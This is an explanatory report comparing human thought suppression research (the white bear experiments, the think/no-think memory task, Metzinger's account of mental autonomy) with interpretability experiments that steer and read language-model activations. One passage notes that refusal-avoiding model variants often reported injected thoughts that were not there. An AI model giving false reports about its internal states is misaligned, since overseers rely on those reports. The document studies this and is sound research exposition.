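# Testing whether humans and AI systems can suppress or redirect their own thoughts

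## What it means to control a thought, and how a model's thoughts are measured

Thought control is the ability to influence one's own thinking by holding something in mind, keeping something out, or breaking off a train of thought. Psychologists have tested it in people for about four decades, often by telling them not to think of a particular thing. Since 2025, researchers have given the same kind of instruction to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and recorded what changes inside them.

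Hearing the instruction "do not think about aquariums" makes a person think of aquariums at least for a moment, so a perfect score is impossible. Someone who reports "yes, I managed it" could mean several things. Aquariums may never have come back after the first second, or they may have come back less often than they would have without any effort. The person may have spent the whole time thinking about a shopping list, or may have noticed a fish tank starting to take shape and cut the image short.

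*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt told the model to write out a given sentence on an unrelated subject and, while writing, either to think about aquariums or not to. A model that obeys writes the same sentence either way, so any success has to be measured in the computation behind the text. Whether the model has succeeded also depends on the comparison. A low standard requires only that the internal trace of aquariums be weaker than it is under "think about aquariums". A much higher standard requires it to be as weak as the trace of a word that the prompt doesn't mention. Between them lies the mention baseline, the trace that a word leaves when the prompt names it without giving any instruction about it. If the trace drops below the "think" level but stays above the mention baseline, the instruction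 has made a difference, but the model still represents aquariums.

### Compliance, suppression, redirection and veto

In the weakest form of success, which this report calls "compliance", an instruction changes a system's internal state, whether or not the system has any power of its own to make or stop such changes. A television also changes channel when someone presses a button, but we don't credit it with self-control. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* acknowledges that a model controls its internal states in a trivial sense, since its own weights (the numbers fixed in training) determine them. The experiment was meant to test for something closer to the intentional control that people have over some of their mental processes.

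Thought suppression is trying to keep a thought out of mind, while redirection is turning to something else and letting the first thought drop away. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, a guide to a memory experiment in which people see a reminder and try to stop the memory that goes with it, calls these direct suppression and thought substitution. Someone trying not to think about an ex-partner could blank their mind, which is direct suppression, or think about an urgent duty, which is substitution. Both lead to similar rates of forgetting, so a memory test alone can't show which one a person used. Similarly, if a model shows only a faint trace of aquariums while copying a sentence, something may have suppressed the concept, or the sentence may just have crowded it out.

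A mental veto is the capacity to intentionally inhibit, suspend or end one's own ongoing mental process. A person can have this capacity without using it, as when someone enjoys a daydream they could stop at any moment. Stopping a thought on command does not establish that someone has the capacity, because the command alone may have caused them to stop.

Psychologists who study movement draw a similar distinction between instructed inhibition, where an outside signal tells a person to withhold an action, and intentional inhibition, where the person decides to withhold it. *Grin and bear it!* credits the second term to Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard. *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* points out that intentional inhibition is harder to study because no external stimulus marks the moment of stopping, and experiments have to work around that. The instruction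 "Do not think about aquariums" is an outside signal, so following it is closer to instructed inhibition.

### Metzinger's account of mental autonomy

In *M-Autonomy* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger details what having a veto over one's own thoughts would involve. He first distinguishes actions from behaviours. Both aim at a goal and both can fail. In an action, a conscious representation of the goal plays a central causal role, the agent can stop or suspend it, and there is usually a feeling of effort and of being the one who acts. A behaviour can be just as purposeful, but it runs automatically, responds less to context, and may begin without the person noticing. It typically feels like one's own, but not like something one is doing.

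Metzinger then applies this distinction to the mind. Deliberately focusing on an object and consciously drawing a conclusion are mental actions. The standard example of a mental behaviour is mind-wandering, meaning spontaneous thought unrelated to the task at hand. Another is the automatic shift of attention towards something striking. Metzinger allows that both behaviours may be adaptive, but the thinker cannot stop them while they last.

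The off switch belongs to what Metzinger calls second-order mental action: a mental action that succeeds by influencing another mental process. Ending a violent fantasy is one example. So is deliberately prolonging a pleasant daydream, or keeping the steps in order during mental arithmetic. In the aquarium case, the image of the fish tank would be a mental behaviour and cutting it short would be a second-order action. Mental autonomy, or "M-autonomy", is the ability to act on one's own mind in this way, and Metzinger breaks it down into four capacities:

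- imposing rules on one's own mental behaviour;
- choosing goals explicitly and sticking to them;
- meeting the demands of rationality, or letting reasons guide the process;
- intentionally inhibiting, suspending or terminating a process that is under way.

The last of these is veto control, which Metzinger suggests may have to be the "central semantic element" of the concept of mental autonomy. He argues that a being that cannot terminate its own activity is not autonomous in any interesting sense. On his account, reasoning is less basic. Rational thought requires veto control, since a thinker must be able to drop a bad line of thought to follow a good one, but a creature could have a high degree of mental autonomy without explicit reasoning.

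A further condition, important for testing, is that people know they can control their thoughts. In the glossary of *The myth of cognitive agency* (2013), Metzinger writes that a mentally autonomous person can in principle suspend or terminate all ongoing conscious mental processes and also *knows* this. This knowledge separates "tuning out", where someone drifts off while aware that they could come back, from "zoning out", where they have lost that awareness too. One of Metzinger's examples falls between the two. A student escapes from a dull lecture into a fantasy, occasionally nudges it in a better direction, and lets go again.

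Metzinger is not entirely consistent about whether someone who has zoned out still has the veto. In some passages he says flatly that the capacity is absent during mind-wandering. In a more careful passage of *M-Autonomy*, he takes what he calls a moderate position, that the person keeps the ability and loses only the conscious knowledge of it. The moderate position seems better, since people who zone out have not lost a skill in the way that a stroke patient might. But it means that someone can have the ability without consciously knowing it, so a test that detects one may miss the other.

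Self-reports also can't settle whether a person controlled a thought. Suppose a meditator says, "I have just realised that I was daydreaming, and I brought my attention back to my breath." Metzinger thinks that in many such cases an unconscious event ended the daydream, and the person only afterwards came to see this as their own doing. If so, even a sincere human report of having vetoed a thought is weak evidence that the person did so.

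Metzinger estimates that people lack this autonomy for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives. He assumes that they are awake for sixteen hours a day and spend 40 per cent of that time mind-wandering, and he adds the conscious thought that people report when woken from dreaming (REM) sleep and from other (NREM) sleep.

| Part of the day | Minutes | Share counted as conscious but not autonomous | Minutes without autonomy |
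|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 960 | 40% | 384 |
| REM sleep | 105 | 81.9% | 86 |
| NREM sleep | 375 | 43% | 161 |
| Whole day | 1,440 | | 631 |

These numbers give about 52 per cent, not two thirds, since Metzinger counts 1,207 conscious minutes a day and 631 of them are not autonomous. The remaining 576 minutes are 40 per cent of twenty-four hours, but that total includes sleep without experience. He calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out illness and intoxication and ignores how gradually children acquire mental autonomy. Still, raising the mind-wandering share to 50 per cent, the top of the range he cites, only brings the result to about 60 per cent.

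The 40 per cent figure is a little high. *Ecological momentary assessment of mind-wandering* (Kawashima, Hinuma and Tanaka, 2023) pooled sixteen studies that had interrupted people during their ordinary day to ask what was on their minds. The average rate of mind-wandering was 34.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 29.6 to 39.4. Rates varied widely between studies and were about ten points higher in those that used participants' own phones. *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance* (Zanesco, Van Dam and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader range, stating that probes commonly catch people wandering 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

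The estimate also counts every minute of mind-wandering as a minute without autonomy, which is doubtful. Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, accepts that people start a considerable number of episodes on purpose, though he thinks these typically turn into unintentional behaviour as they unfold. Arango-Munoz and Bermúdez (2021), in *Intentional mind-wandering as intentional omission*, explain deliberate wandering as intentionally not controlling one's thoughts. Someone who stops controlling their thoughts while knowing they could resume seems to meet Metzinger's own definition of autonomy. The figures therefore support the claim that people lack autonomy for about half of conscious life, perhaps less. That is still enough to support Metzinger's broader complaint that philosophers have treated controlled, effortful thinking as the normal case when it is at best one of two normal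 cases.

Metzinger classes mental autonomy as a functional property, one defined by what causes a state and what the state causes in turn, whatever the underlying material. A footnote in *M-Autonomy* concludes that a machine could in principle have it. But the same article describes it as a property that a *self-conscious* system has or lacks, and places the required knowledge in the system's conscious model of itself. On that reading, a machine that stopped a process on cue would have met only part of the definition.

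### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model works on text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the list encodes little more than the token's identity in the first layer. By the last layer, it holds the information needed to predict the next token. An activation is this list at one layer for one token.

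Attention is the part of each layer that lets the calculation at one token use the activations of earlier tokens. This is how a word in the instruction can affect a sentence that the model writes much later. A prohibition that contains the word "aquariums" therefore keeps that word available to later calculations, whereas a person can forget the instruction.

Training has two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which predicts how a text will continue. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows requests. A base model may treat "do not think about aquariums" as a line in a document and continue the text, so much of an assistant's tendency to follow the instruction comes from post-training.

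To look for aquariums in an activation, researchers first need to know what the concept looks like there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* uses a simple recipe. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums." and record the activation just before the answer begins. Do the same for other randomly chosen words, take the average, and subtract it:

concept vector for *aquariums* = activation for *aquariums* − average activation for the other words

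The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information, and leaves a direction that stands for aquariums. Researchers can then take each token of the copied sentence and ask how closely its activation, *a*, points along the concept vector, *v*. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *v*) = (*a* · *v*) / (|*a*| |*v*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, *a* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0) give 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling *a* to (6, 8) still gives 0.6, because only direction matters. A single value means little, so the experiment also measures the similarity to the vectors of unrelated words as a baseline.

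Exactly what the vector measures is less certain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* warns that a concept vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. The recipe records the model when it is about to talk about aquariums, so the vector probably also includes a readiness to speak about them, which is a problem for a test of silent thought.

A probe is a more elaborate tool for the same job. Researchers collect many activations, label each one (for example, by whether the text was about fish), and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations*, instead starts from the model's output and identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to say.

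Researchers can also write to activations by adding a concept vector while the model runs, which is called steering or injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never claimed to find one in 100 trials without an injection. So the vector at least sometimes affects the model in a way that fits its label. Post-training also affected the results. Some variants built on the same base models, but trained to avoid refusals, often reported injected thoughts that were not there, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for another.

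### Why people are harder to read

Nobody can copy out a person's thoughts in this way. Kawashima and colleagues call self-report the only direct tool for assessing private mind-wandering, but asking people about their thoughts may disturb those thoughts. In their analysis, people who received more probes per day reported less wandering, though the effect was no longer significant when they excluded one outlying study. Testing memory later is a less direct method. If people recall an item worse after trying to keep it out of mind, the attempt probably affected their memory of it.

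Brain recordings help, but they also need interpreting. *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories* compared people who suppressed a memory directly with people who recalled a substitute. Relative to ordinary recall, activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in recalling memories, fell during direct suppression but did not reliably change during substitution. The paper interprets this difference as a sign that direct suppression disrupts retrieval, because recalling any memory, whether the original or a substitute, probably needs the hippocampus. This is a reasonable inference from a region's activity to what a person was doing with a thought.

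A model computes all its activations whenever it runs, so researchers can record them without disturbing it. They can also rerun the same text with only the word "not" removed, whereas a person would be changed by the first trial. The meaning of the activations remains uncertain. A higher cosine similarity with the aquariums vector shows only that two lists of numbers are more closely aligned. Calling that a thought about aquariums requires further evidence from baselines, injection experiments, and what the model does next.

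## The white bear experiments: trying not to think of something

Psychologists in the 1980s could not read an image from someone's brain, so they relied on people to report their thoughts by speaking or ringing a bell. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, describes an experiment with 34 students at Trinity University in Texas. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and, for five minutes, practised saying aloud everything that came to mind. The experimenter then told half of them to continue for another five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they said "white bear" or thought of one. For the last five minutes, they were asked to try to think of a white bear, again ringing the bell each time. The other half did the same two tasks in the opposite order.

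The researchers counted bell rings and spoken mentions, treating a ring and a mention that came together as one thought. These are the average totals for five minutes:

| Group | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Expression first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

On average, the students thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to, about a third as often as when they were trying to think of it. As with the aquariums, this result meets the low standard but not the high one. The experiment didn't measure how often students think of the bear when nobody has mentioned it, because both groups had instructions about the bear throughout.

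The rebound is a separate result, shown in the right-hand column. Both groups were trying to think of the bear, but those who had just spent five minutes suppressing the thought had it 22 times, compared with 16 times for those who had not. One weakness of this comparison is that the group that had suppressed the thought was in its second period, while the other group was in its first. Tiredness can't easily explain the difference, because it should have lowered the count. The rate of bell-ringing rose over the five minutes after suppression, whereas it fell in each of the other three periods.

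### One distractor instead of many

On the tapes, many students said soon after hearing the instruction that they planned to think of something else. They were therefore redirecting their thoughts, although the instruction had only told them what to avoid. The bear almost always came back when a student had finished a sentence or a thought and fallen silent. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* criticises the experiment because the wording leaves open whether to use direct suppression or substitution, and nobody checked which one people chose. Later studies gave separate instructions for different strategies. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study sheds light on how to clear thoughts* (2021) describes one in which 60 volunteers in a brain scanner held a picture in mind and then had to replace it with another, clear their mind of everything or suppress that one picture.

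Wegner and colleagues thought that unplanned redirection caused the rebound. Someone avoiding the bear might turn to the light switch, find it dull, remember the instruction, and so think of the bear again. They then try the chair, or last night's film. Each of these becomes weakly linked to the bear as something they thought about instead, so once the ban ends, many things in the room remind them of it.

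If that is right, a single distractor should produce fewer reminders and a smaller rebound. The team tested this in a second experiment, with usable recordings from 49 students. Two groups repeated the original conditions. A third group suppressed first and was also told to try to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind.

In the later period, when everyone was trying to think of the bear, students who had suppressed it without a distractor reported 34 thoughts of it. The Volkswagen group reported 21, and students who had not suppressed it beforehand reported 15. Those who had suppressed it without a distractor also spent longer talking about the bear, at 116 seconds compared with about 65 in each of the other groups, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

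The Volkswagen distractor did not clearly reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression. The group given it had about six intrusions and the group without a distractor about nine, but the difference was not reliable. The reminder explanation received only partial support. If it were fully right, students who mentioned the car more often should have had fewer thoughts of the bear afterwards, but they did not. A planned distractor seems to reduce the later rebound, at least in this small experiment, but the reasons remain unclear.

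### Ironic process theory

In 1994 Wegner proposed a broader explanation, ironic process theory, which *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) describes and tests. According to the theory, two processes run at the same time during suppression. One deliberately searches for other things to think about, such as holiday plans. This search takes effort and works less well when attention is needed elsewhere. The other process automatically checks for the forbidden thought. It takes little effort and works outside awareness, but because it keeps looking for the bear, it makes the bear easier to bring to mind.

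As long as the search has enough attention, distractors fill the mind and the monitor rarely finds anything. Remembering a string of digits, answering under time pressure or putting up with pain adds what psychologists call "cognitive load". Load weakens the search while the monitor keeps running, so thoughts of the bear return. The theory therefore predicts that people under load who try *not* to think of the bear will think of it more than people who are trying to think of it. Wegner and Ralph Erber reported this reversal in 1992. Suppressors had the thought less than people concentrating on it when there was no load, but more when there was.

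This backfiring during suppression is called the "immediate enhancement effect". It is easy to misread because load also makes it harder to concentrate on a bear. Wang and colleagues point out that in the early experiments, suppressors had more target thoughts under load and concentrators had fewer, and both changes contributed to the gap between them. The effect therefore doesn't establish that suppressing a thought under load is worse than leaving it alone. Testing that would require a control group free to think about anything, but Wang and colleagues excluded studies that had only that kind of control, reasoning that someone with no mental goal can't ironically fail to achieve it.

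Ironic process theory also offers an explanation of the rebound, which is that the thought the monitor was looking for is still easy to reach when a person stops searching for distractors. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes another explanation, in which people notice that they still think of the bear, infer that they must want to, and do so once they are allowed. A further explanation is reactance, in which people want to do what someone has forbidden. Wegner and colleagues considered reactance in 1987 and rejected it as an explanation of the rebound. The students who began by having to think of the bear had also lost some freedom, so reactance should have led them to avoid it unusually well later, but they did not. Reactance may still explain some failures during suppression, and *Taming the white bear* reports that people suppress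 a thought better when there is less pressure to react against.

A simpler problem, as with the aquariums, is that the instruction names the bear, so people must remember what they are trying not to think of. Niczyporuk attributes this objection to Michael Anderson and a colleague, who avoid the problem in their memory experiments by showing people only a reminder. She replies that everyday intrusive thoughts are similar, since people usually know exactly what they want to keep out, and that people often manage to think less about something the instruction has named.

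### What the meta-analyses found

The first large meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), found a small to moderate rebound that varied with the type of thought and the method of measurement. Neither this analysis nor a second one in 2012 found that suppression backfires while people are still trying to suppress the thought. Wang and colleagues argued that both had missed this effect because they did not analyse studies with and without cognitive load separately.

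Their own analysis covers 31 studies. It expresses each result as *d*, the average for suppressors minus the average for the comparison group, divided by the pooled standard deviation. A positive value means suppressors had the thought more often, or that it came to mind more easily. The last column adjusts for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they show an effect.

| Effect | Number of results | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted *d* |
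|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 | −0.53 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | +0.34 | +0.07 to +0.61 | +0.52 |
| Rebound afterwards | 41 | +0.19 | +0.02 to +0.35 | −0.07 |

The reduction during suppression without cognitive load is the most robust result. The effect is smaller after the adjustment but still clearly negative. When people have no other task, they can suppress a thought for a few minutes, having it much less often than people who are concentrating on it.

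The evidence is much weaker for the rebound, the effect that made the white bear experiments famous. The adjusted figure is indistinguishable from zero, and 19 of the 41 results go in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the effect doesn't exist, because the adjustment is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. Niczyporuk is more sceptical and thinks publication bias may have produced the effect. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, calls the findings highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental artefacts.

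Backfiring under load falls somewhere in between, and the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Of the seven results in the average, the five positive ones all came from indirect measures, such as how much a forbidden word slows people down when they have to name the colour of its ink. The two negative ones came from self-report. The whole data set shows the same split. All six results from indirect measures during suppression are positive, including the only one without load, while 32 of the 36 results from self-report are negative. On these numbers alone, the kind of measure predicts the outcome about as well as load does.

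Wang and colleagues notice part of this pattern and suggest that people may under-report a thought to look as if they are following instructions. Wegner and Erber compared people with and without load, which provides some evidence that load itself matters. But most of the other studies imposed load on everyone, so they can't separate the two explanations. It is also unclear what the indirect measures capture, since Niczyporuk notes that they often fail to correlate with reported thoughts.

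Nearly all of these experiments lasted ten minutes or less. In the one study that asked people to suppress a thought for four days, the suppressors reported far more intrusions than the comparison group (*d* = 1.67), but the study had only 32 participants. In every case, an experimenter told people what to suppress. Outside the laboratory, as Wang and colleagues point out, people mostly decide for themselves to push a thought away, so the white bear literature is largely evidence about suppressing thoughts on instruction.

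### Images that people said they had kept out

Self-reports and indirect measures may disagree because people leave out thoughts they have had, or because something remains that they can't report. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2020), in *Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression*, investigated the second possibility with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen that active brain regions take from the blood.

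According to *Can't get you outta my head* (2020), UNSW's account of the study, 15 people took part. A written prompt named either green broccoli or a red apple. In some trials, participants visualised the object. In others, they tried to keep any image of it out of mind for 12 seconds without replacing it with another thought, then said whether they had succeeded. The ban on replacement thoughts ruled out the strategy many of Wegner's students had used. Eight people were confident they had kept the image out.

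The researchers trained an algorithm on patterns of brain activity from when people deliberately imagined each object, then applied it to the trials in which people reported successful suppression. It could still identify the forbidden object, broccoli or apple, from activity in visual areas. "Decodable" here means that the algorithm was right reliably more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two objects. Some information about the object therefore remained, and it resembled the pattern for imagining that object, but the result does not show that the brain held a complete, hidden picture of it.

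An earlier version of the study, *Decoding non-conscious thought representations during successful thought suppression*, reported decoding from executive areas (those involved in control) as well as visual ones, with algorithms trained on brain activity from seeing the objects as well as from imagining them. The published abstract mentions only visual areas and training on imagery, so the narrower result is the one to rely on.

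Koenig-Robert and Pearson conclude that the suppressed thoughts continued outside awareness. That is possible, but people may also have had a faint image and not thought it worth counting, or forgotten a brief one by the end of the 12 seconds. Wegner's team had already found, in a follow-up to the 1987 experiment, that people reported fewer intrusions if they had not first practised thinking aloud, perhaps because they were less comfortable admitting to them. The prompt may also have caused the trace, since everyone had just read the object's name, and comparing visualising with suppressing does not show the effect of reading the name alone.

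*Measuring Thought-Control Failure*, by Kwok, Leys and colleagues, found a similar result using binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the two compete for awareness. People who had been trying not to think of a red object were then more likely to see the red picture, according to Neuroscience News' *Don't even think about it*. The bias did not appear when people had thought of something else instead. This supports redirection more directly than the Volkswagen experiment, where the benefit appeared only later.

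People in the white bear studies did reduce the thoughts they reported, and a trace in visual cortex doesn't mean that the thought bothered anyone. Pearson therefore goes too far when he says, in UNSW's account, that the scans help explain why forcefully trying not to think about something "always fails". In the scanner, executive areas were more active when people said they had succeeded, and visual and memory areas were more active when they said they had failed. A person's report can help distinguish a better attempt from a worse one, even though "it never came to mind" is poor evidence that there was no trace of the thought.

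## The think/no-think experiments: stopping a memory from coming to mind

If keeping a thought out of mind changes how well people remember it later, researchers can test for that change without asking people what they were thinking. Anderson and Green (2001) designed such an experiment in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, adapting a movement test in which people must hold back a habitual response whenever a certain signal appears. In the memory version, people must avoid recalling a word.

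Participants first learn pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until seeing "ordeal" brings "roach" to mind. They then see only the first word from some of the pairs, usually for three seconds at a time. In today's standard version, when the word is green ("think"), they recall its partner and keep it in mind. When the word is red ("no-think"), they keep reading it but try not to let its partner come to mind. Each word keeps its colour and appears about ten times. A third set of pairs, the baseline, does not appear in this phase. Finally, participants take an unexpected memory test, in which they try to recall the partner of every first word, including the red ones.

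*Controlling unwanted memories*, a 2025 review, explains that participants must keep the word "roach" out of awareness, not just avoid saying it. They must also look at the reminder the whole time, so that they can't keep the memory from coming to mind simply by looking away.

Anderson and Green found that people later had more trouble recalling words they had repeatedly avoided thinking about. This suppression-induced forgetting increased with the number of times they had avoided a word, and it persisted even when they were rewarded for correct answers.

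### Why the untouched pairs matter

Hellerstedt, Johansson and Anderson (2016), in *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, ran a version in Sweden that shows how the scoring works. They analysed data from 32 people, who each had 24 think pairs, 24 no-think pairs and 12 baseline pairs. Each think and no-think reminder appeared eight times. Participants had learned about 80 per cent of the pairs beforehand, and the scores count only those pairs. On the final test, they recalled 95 per cent of the baseline words, 94.5 per cent of the think words and 89.7 per cent of the no-think words.

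People recalled 5.3 percentage points fewer of the no-think words than of the baseline words, and this gap is the measure of forgetting. Each person had learned about 19 of the no-think words, so suppression made them forget roughly one more word.

Comparing no-think words with think words can't by itself show that suppression causes forgetting, because people practise the think words repeatedly, and practice can improve memory. Suppose another experiment found 95 per cent recall for think words and 85 per cent for both of the other sets. Practice would then explain the whole ten-point gap between think and no-think words, and suppression would have caused no forgetting. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, accept that such a gap shows only that people missed out on the usual benefit of a reminder.

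People neither practice nor suppress the baseline words. They learn them at the same time as the others, so their recall of these words shows how much they would forget in an hour or so anyway. Researchers rotate the word lists between conditions across participants so that a list of hard words isn't always the no-think list. It is surprising when people recall fewer no-think words than baseline words, because they have seen a reminder of each no-think word many times and no reminders of the baseline words. Something about seeing those reminders made the no-think words harder to recall.

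### A different route to the same word

A reliable drop below baseline doesn't establish that the memory itself was inhibited. *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting* (van Schie, Fawcett and Anderson, 2023) describes two other explanations. Someone who has learned the pair "statue" and "paint" might avoid "paint" by thinking of the Statue of Liberty. "Statue" would then bring up "liberty" later, which would get in the way of recalling "paint". Psychologists call this interference. Alternatively, the link between "statue" and "paint" might weaken, which they call unlearning. On either account, "paint" should be as easy as ever to recall from a different cue.

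The independent-probe test checks this with a reminder that people did not see during suppression, such as "brush – p". If they still recall "paint" less often than baseline words, the memory of "paint" seems to be impaired, not just its link to "statue". Anderson and Green used such a test from the start and concluded that people suppress the memory itself.

In *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta*, Castiglione, Wagner and colleagues (2019) gave both tests to 42 people. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they had published their plan in advance. The table shows their results alongside the Swedish ones and those of *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, in which people tried to suppress memories of pictures of scenes.

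| Experiment and test | Baseline | No-think | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerstedt and colleagues, original reminder | 95% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| *Direct Suppression*, original reminder | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Castiglione and colleagues, original reminder | 87% | 82.5% | no reliable difference from baseline |
| Castiglione and colleagues, new reminder | 78% | 72% | 70% |

The bottom row supports inhibition, since people recalled no-think words less often even with a new reminder. But they recalled think words even less often, and they hadn't tried to suppress those. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, a guide for other laboratories by Davide Nardo and Michael Anderson, discusses a possible reason. Someone who keeps recalling "bank" from "river" comes to think of "bank" as a riverside, which makes "money – b" a poor reminder. This explanation is reasonable, but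 it means that a low score on the independent probe can have causes other than inhibition.

### Stopping a memory or pressing a button

A more direct challenge came in 2009, when another laboratory added a third task, in which participants just pressed the Enter key when they saw certain reminders. On both kinds of test, they later forgot the partners of those words about as much as the partners of no-think words. The researchers proposed that seeing a reminder partly activates the old memory and attaches to it a record of whatever the person is doing, which later interferes with recall. If so, "not thinking" would cause forgetting in the same way as other activities, without a mechanism that suppresses the memory.

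van Schie and colleagues noticed that participants in that experiment had received no colour signals. They had to find out by trial and error which word called for which task, so they may often have begun to recall a partner, remembered their earlier mistake and stopped. Some button presses would then have included the very thing that they were supposed to replace. The test with new reminders had also always come last, after people had already searched their memory once.

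The team ran two experiments with 80 students each. Half of the students suppressed memories and half pressed the space bar. When students had to learn the tasks by trial and error, both groups forgot. When red and green letters indicated what to do, only the suppression group forgot. Across both experiments, among students who took the new-reminder test first, suppression caused reliable forgetting but pressing the bar did not.

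This makes it unlikely that just any activity will produce the effect. The evidence is not strong, though, because the difference between the two groups in the colour-coded experiment was only just significant (*p* = 0.042). Also, nobody observed the button-pressers stopping themselves in the trial-and-error version. That is an inference from the fact that their forgetting disappeared when the confusing procedure was removed.

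### Blocking a memory or replacing it

Most researchers now tell participants not to replace the unwanted word with anything, a method called direct suppression. *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, by Roland Benoit and Michael Anderson, compared this with substitution. Participants learned to associate reminders with other words, such as "beach" with "Africa", and then learned a substitute, such as "snorkel", for some of the reminders. One group blocked "Africa" while concentrating on "beach", and the other recalled "snorkel" to keep "Africa" out of mind.

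Both groups also forgot at similar rates when Benoit and Anderson used a new reminder, "continent – A". If substitution worked only by giving "beach" a competing partner, it shouldn't cause forgetting when "beach" is absent. Benoit and Anderson suggest that selecting a weaker memory over a stronger one can itself weaken the stronger one. Redirecting a thought may therefore also involve some inhibition, although memory scores don't measure how much.

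The groups differed more clearly in their brain scans. Along with the drop in hippocampal activity mentioned earlier, direct suppression involved more activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that helps control behaviour. Substitution involved areas on the left that help people select among competing memories.

### Evidence of a brake

Anderson, Ochsner and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Systems Underlying the Suppression of Unwanted Memories*, had already found this combination of more prefrontal and less hippocampal activity. The usual interpretation is that the prefrontal cortex signals the hippocampus to stop retrieving. But these scans compared no-think trials with think trials, so they have the same baseline problem. The hippocampus may be less active in no-think trials just because the person isn't recalling anything.

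Other results make active stopping more plausible. Niczyporuk describes studies in which hippocampal activity fell below baseline, and others in which people had poorer memory for unrelated things they saw around the time of a no-think trial. Researchers call this memory effect the "amnesic shadow". It is much easier to explain if suppression briefly disrupts the hippocampus as a whole than if people merely fail to recall one word.

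Benoit and Anderson also tried to establish the direction of influence between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. They fitted several models to the direct suppression data, and the kind that fit best included an influence of the prefrontal cortex on the hippocampus. This influence tended to be negative among people who forgot more, as expected if the prefrontal cortex inhibits the hippocampus. But that group contained only nine people, and the result fell slightly short of statistical significance.

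If stopping a memory resembles stopping a movement, the two should share some brain activity. Castiglione and colleagues tested this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. After the memory task, participants pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed. On about a quarter of trials, the arrow turned red and they had to stop themselves from pressing. When they succeeded, beta waves (roughly 13 to 20 cycles per second) were stronger in a signal from the right front of the head. Beta waves in the same signal also strengthened within about 300 milliseconds of a no-think reminder, and more so when people said afterwards that the word had not come to mind.

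The signal appears before people have had long to think, which suggests that it helps to prevent retrieval. The match between the tasks is imperfect, because the frequencies differed slightly and people who stopped movements faster did not reliably forget more words. The team also replaced seven participants who lacked the right-frontal signal, so the result applies to people who have it. The result supports a shared way of stopping on command. Both tasks test instructed inhibition, since the red letters, like the red arrow, are an outside stop signal.

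Sometimes the unwanted word comes to mind anyway and people have to push it out. To track these intrusions, many researchers ask participants after each trial whether the word came to mind never, briefly or often. In several studies, the word came to mind on about 60 per cent of early no-think trials, and nearly half as often after repeated practice.

Hellerstedt's Swedish team used EEG to record brain activity during intrusions. When people deliberately recalled a word and held it in mind, the EEG showed a slow negative wave, which earlier research had linked to keeping something in working memory. This wave lasted 909 milliseconds on average, while a similar wave during intrusions lasted only 579 milliseconds. The team thinks that the word briefly entered awareness and that people then removed it, as instructed.

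This is close to what Metzinger means by terminating a mental process that is already under way. But an unwanted word might also fade sooner because the person isn't trying to hold it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a third condition in which the word comes to mind and people try neither to keep it nor to push it away.

### Checking that people obeyed

Participants have little reason to suppress the word "roach" because it isn't a painful memory. If they suspect a memory test, they have a reason to rehearse it, because they want to look clever. The guide therefore recommends presenting the experiment as a study of attention and removing every mention of memory, including on posters and the laboratory door.

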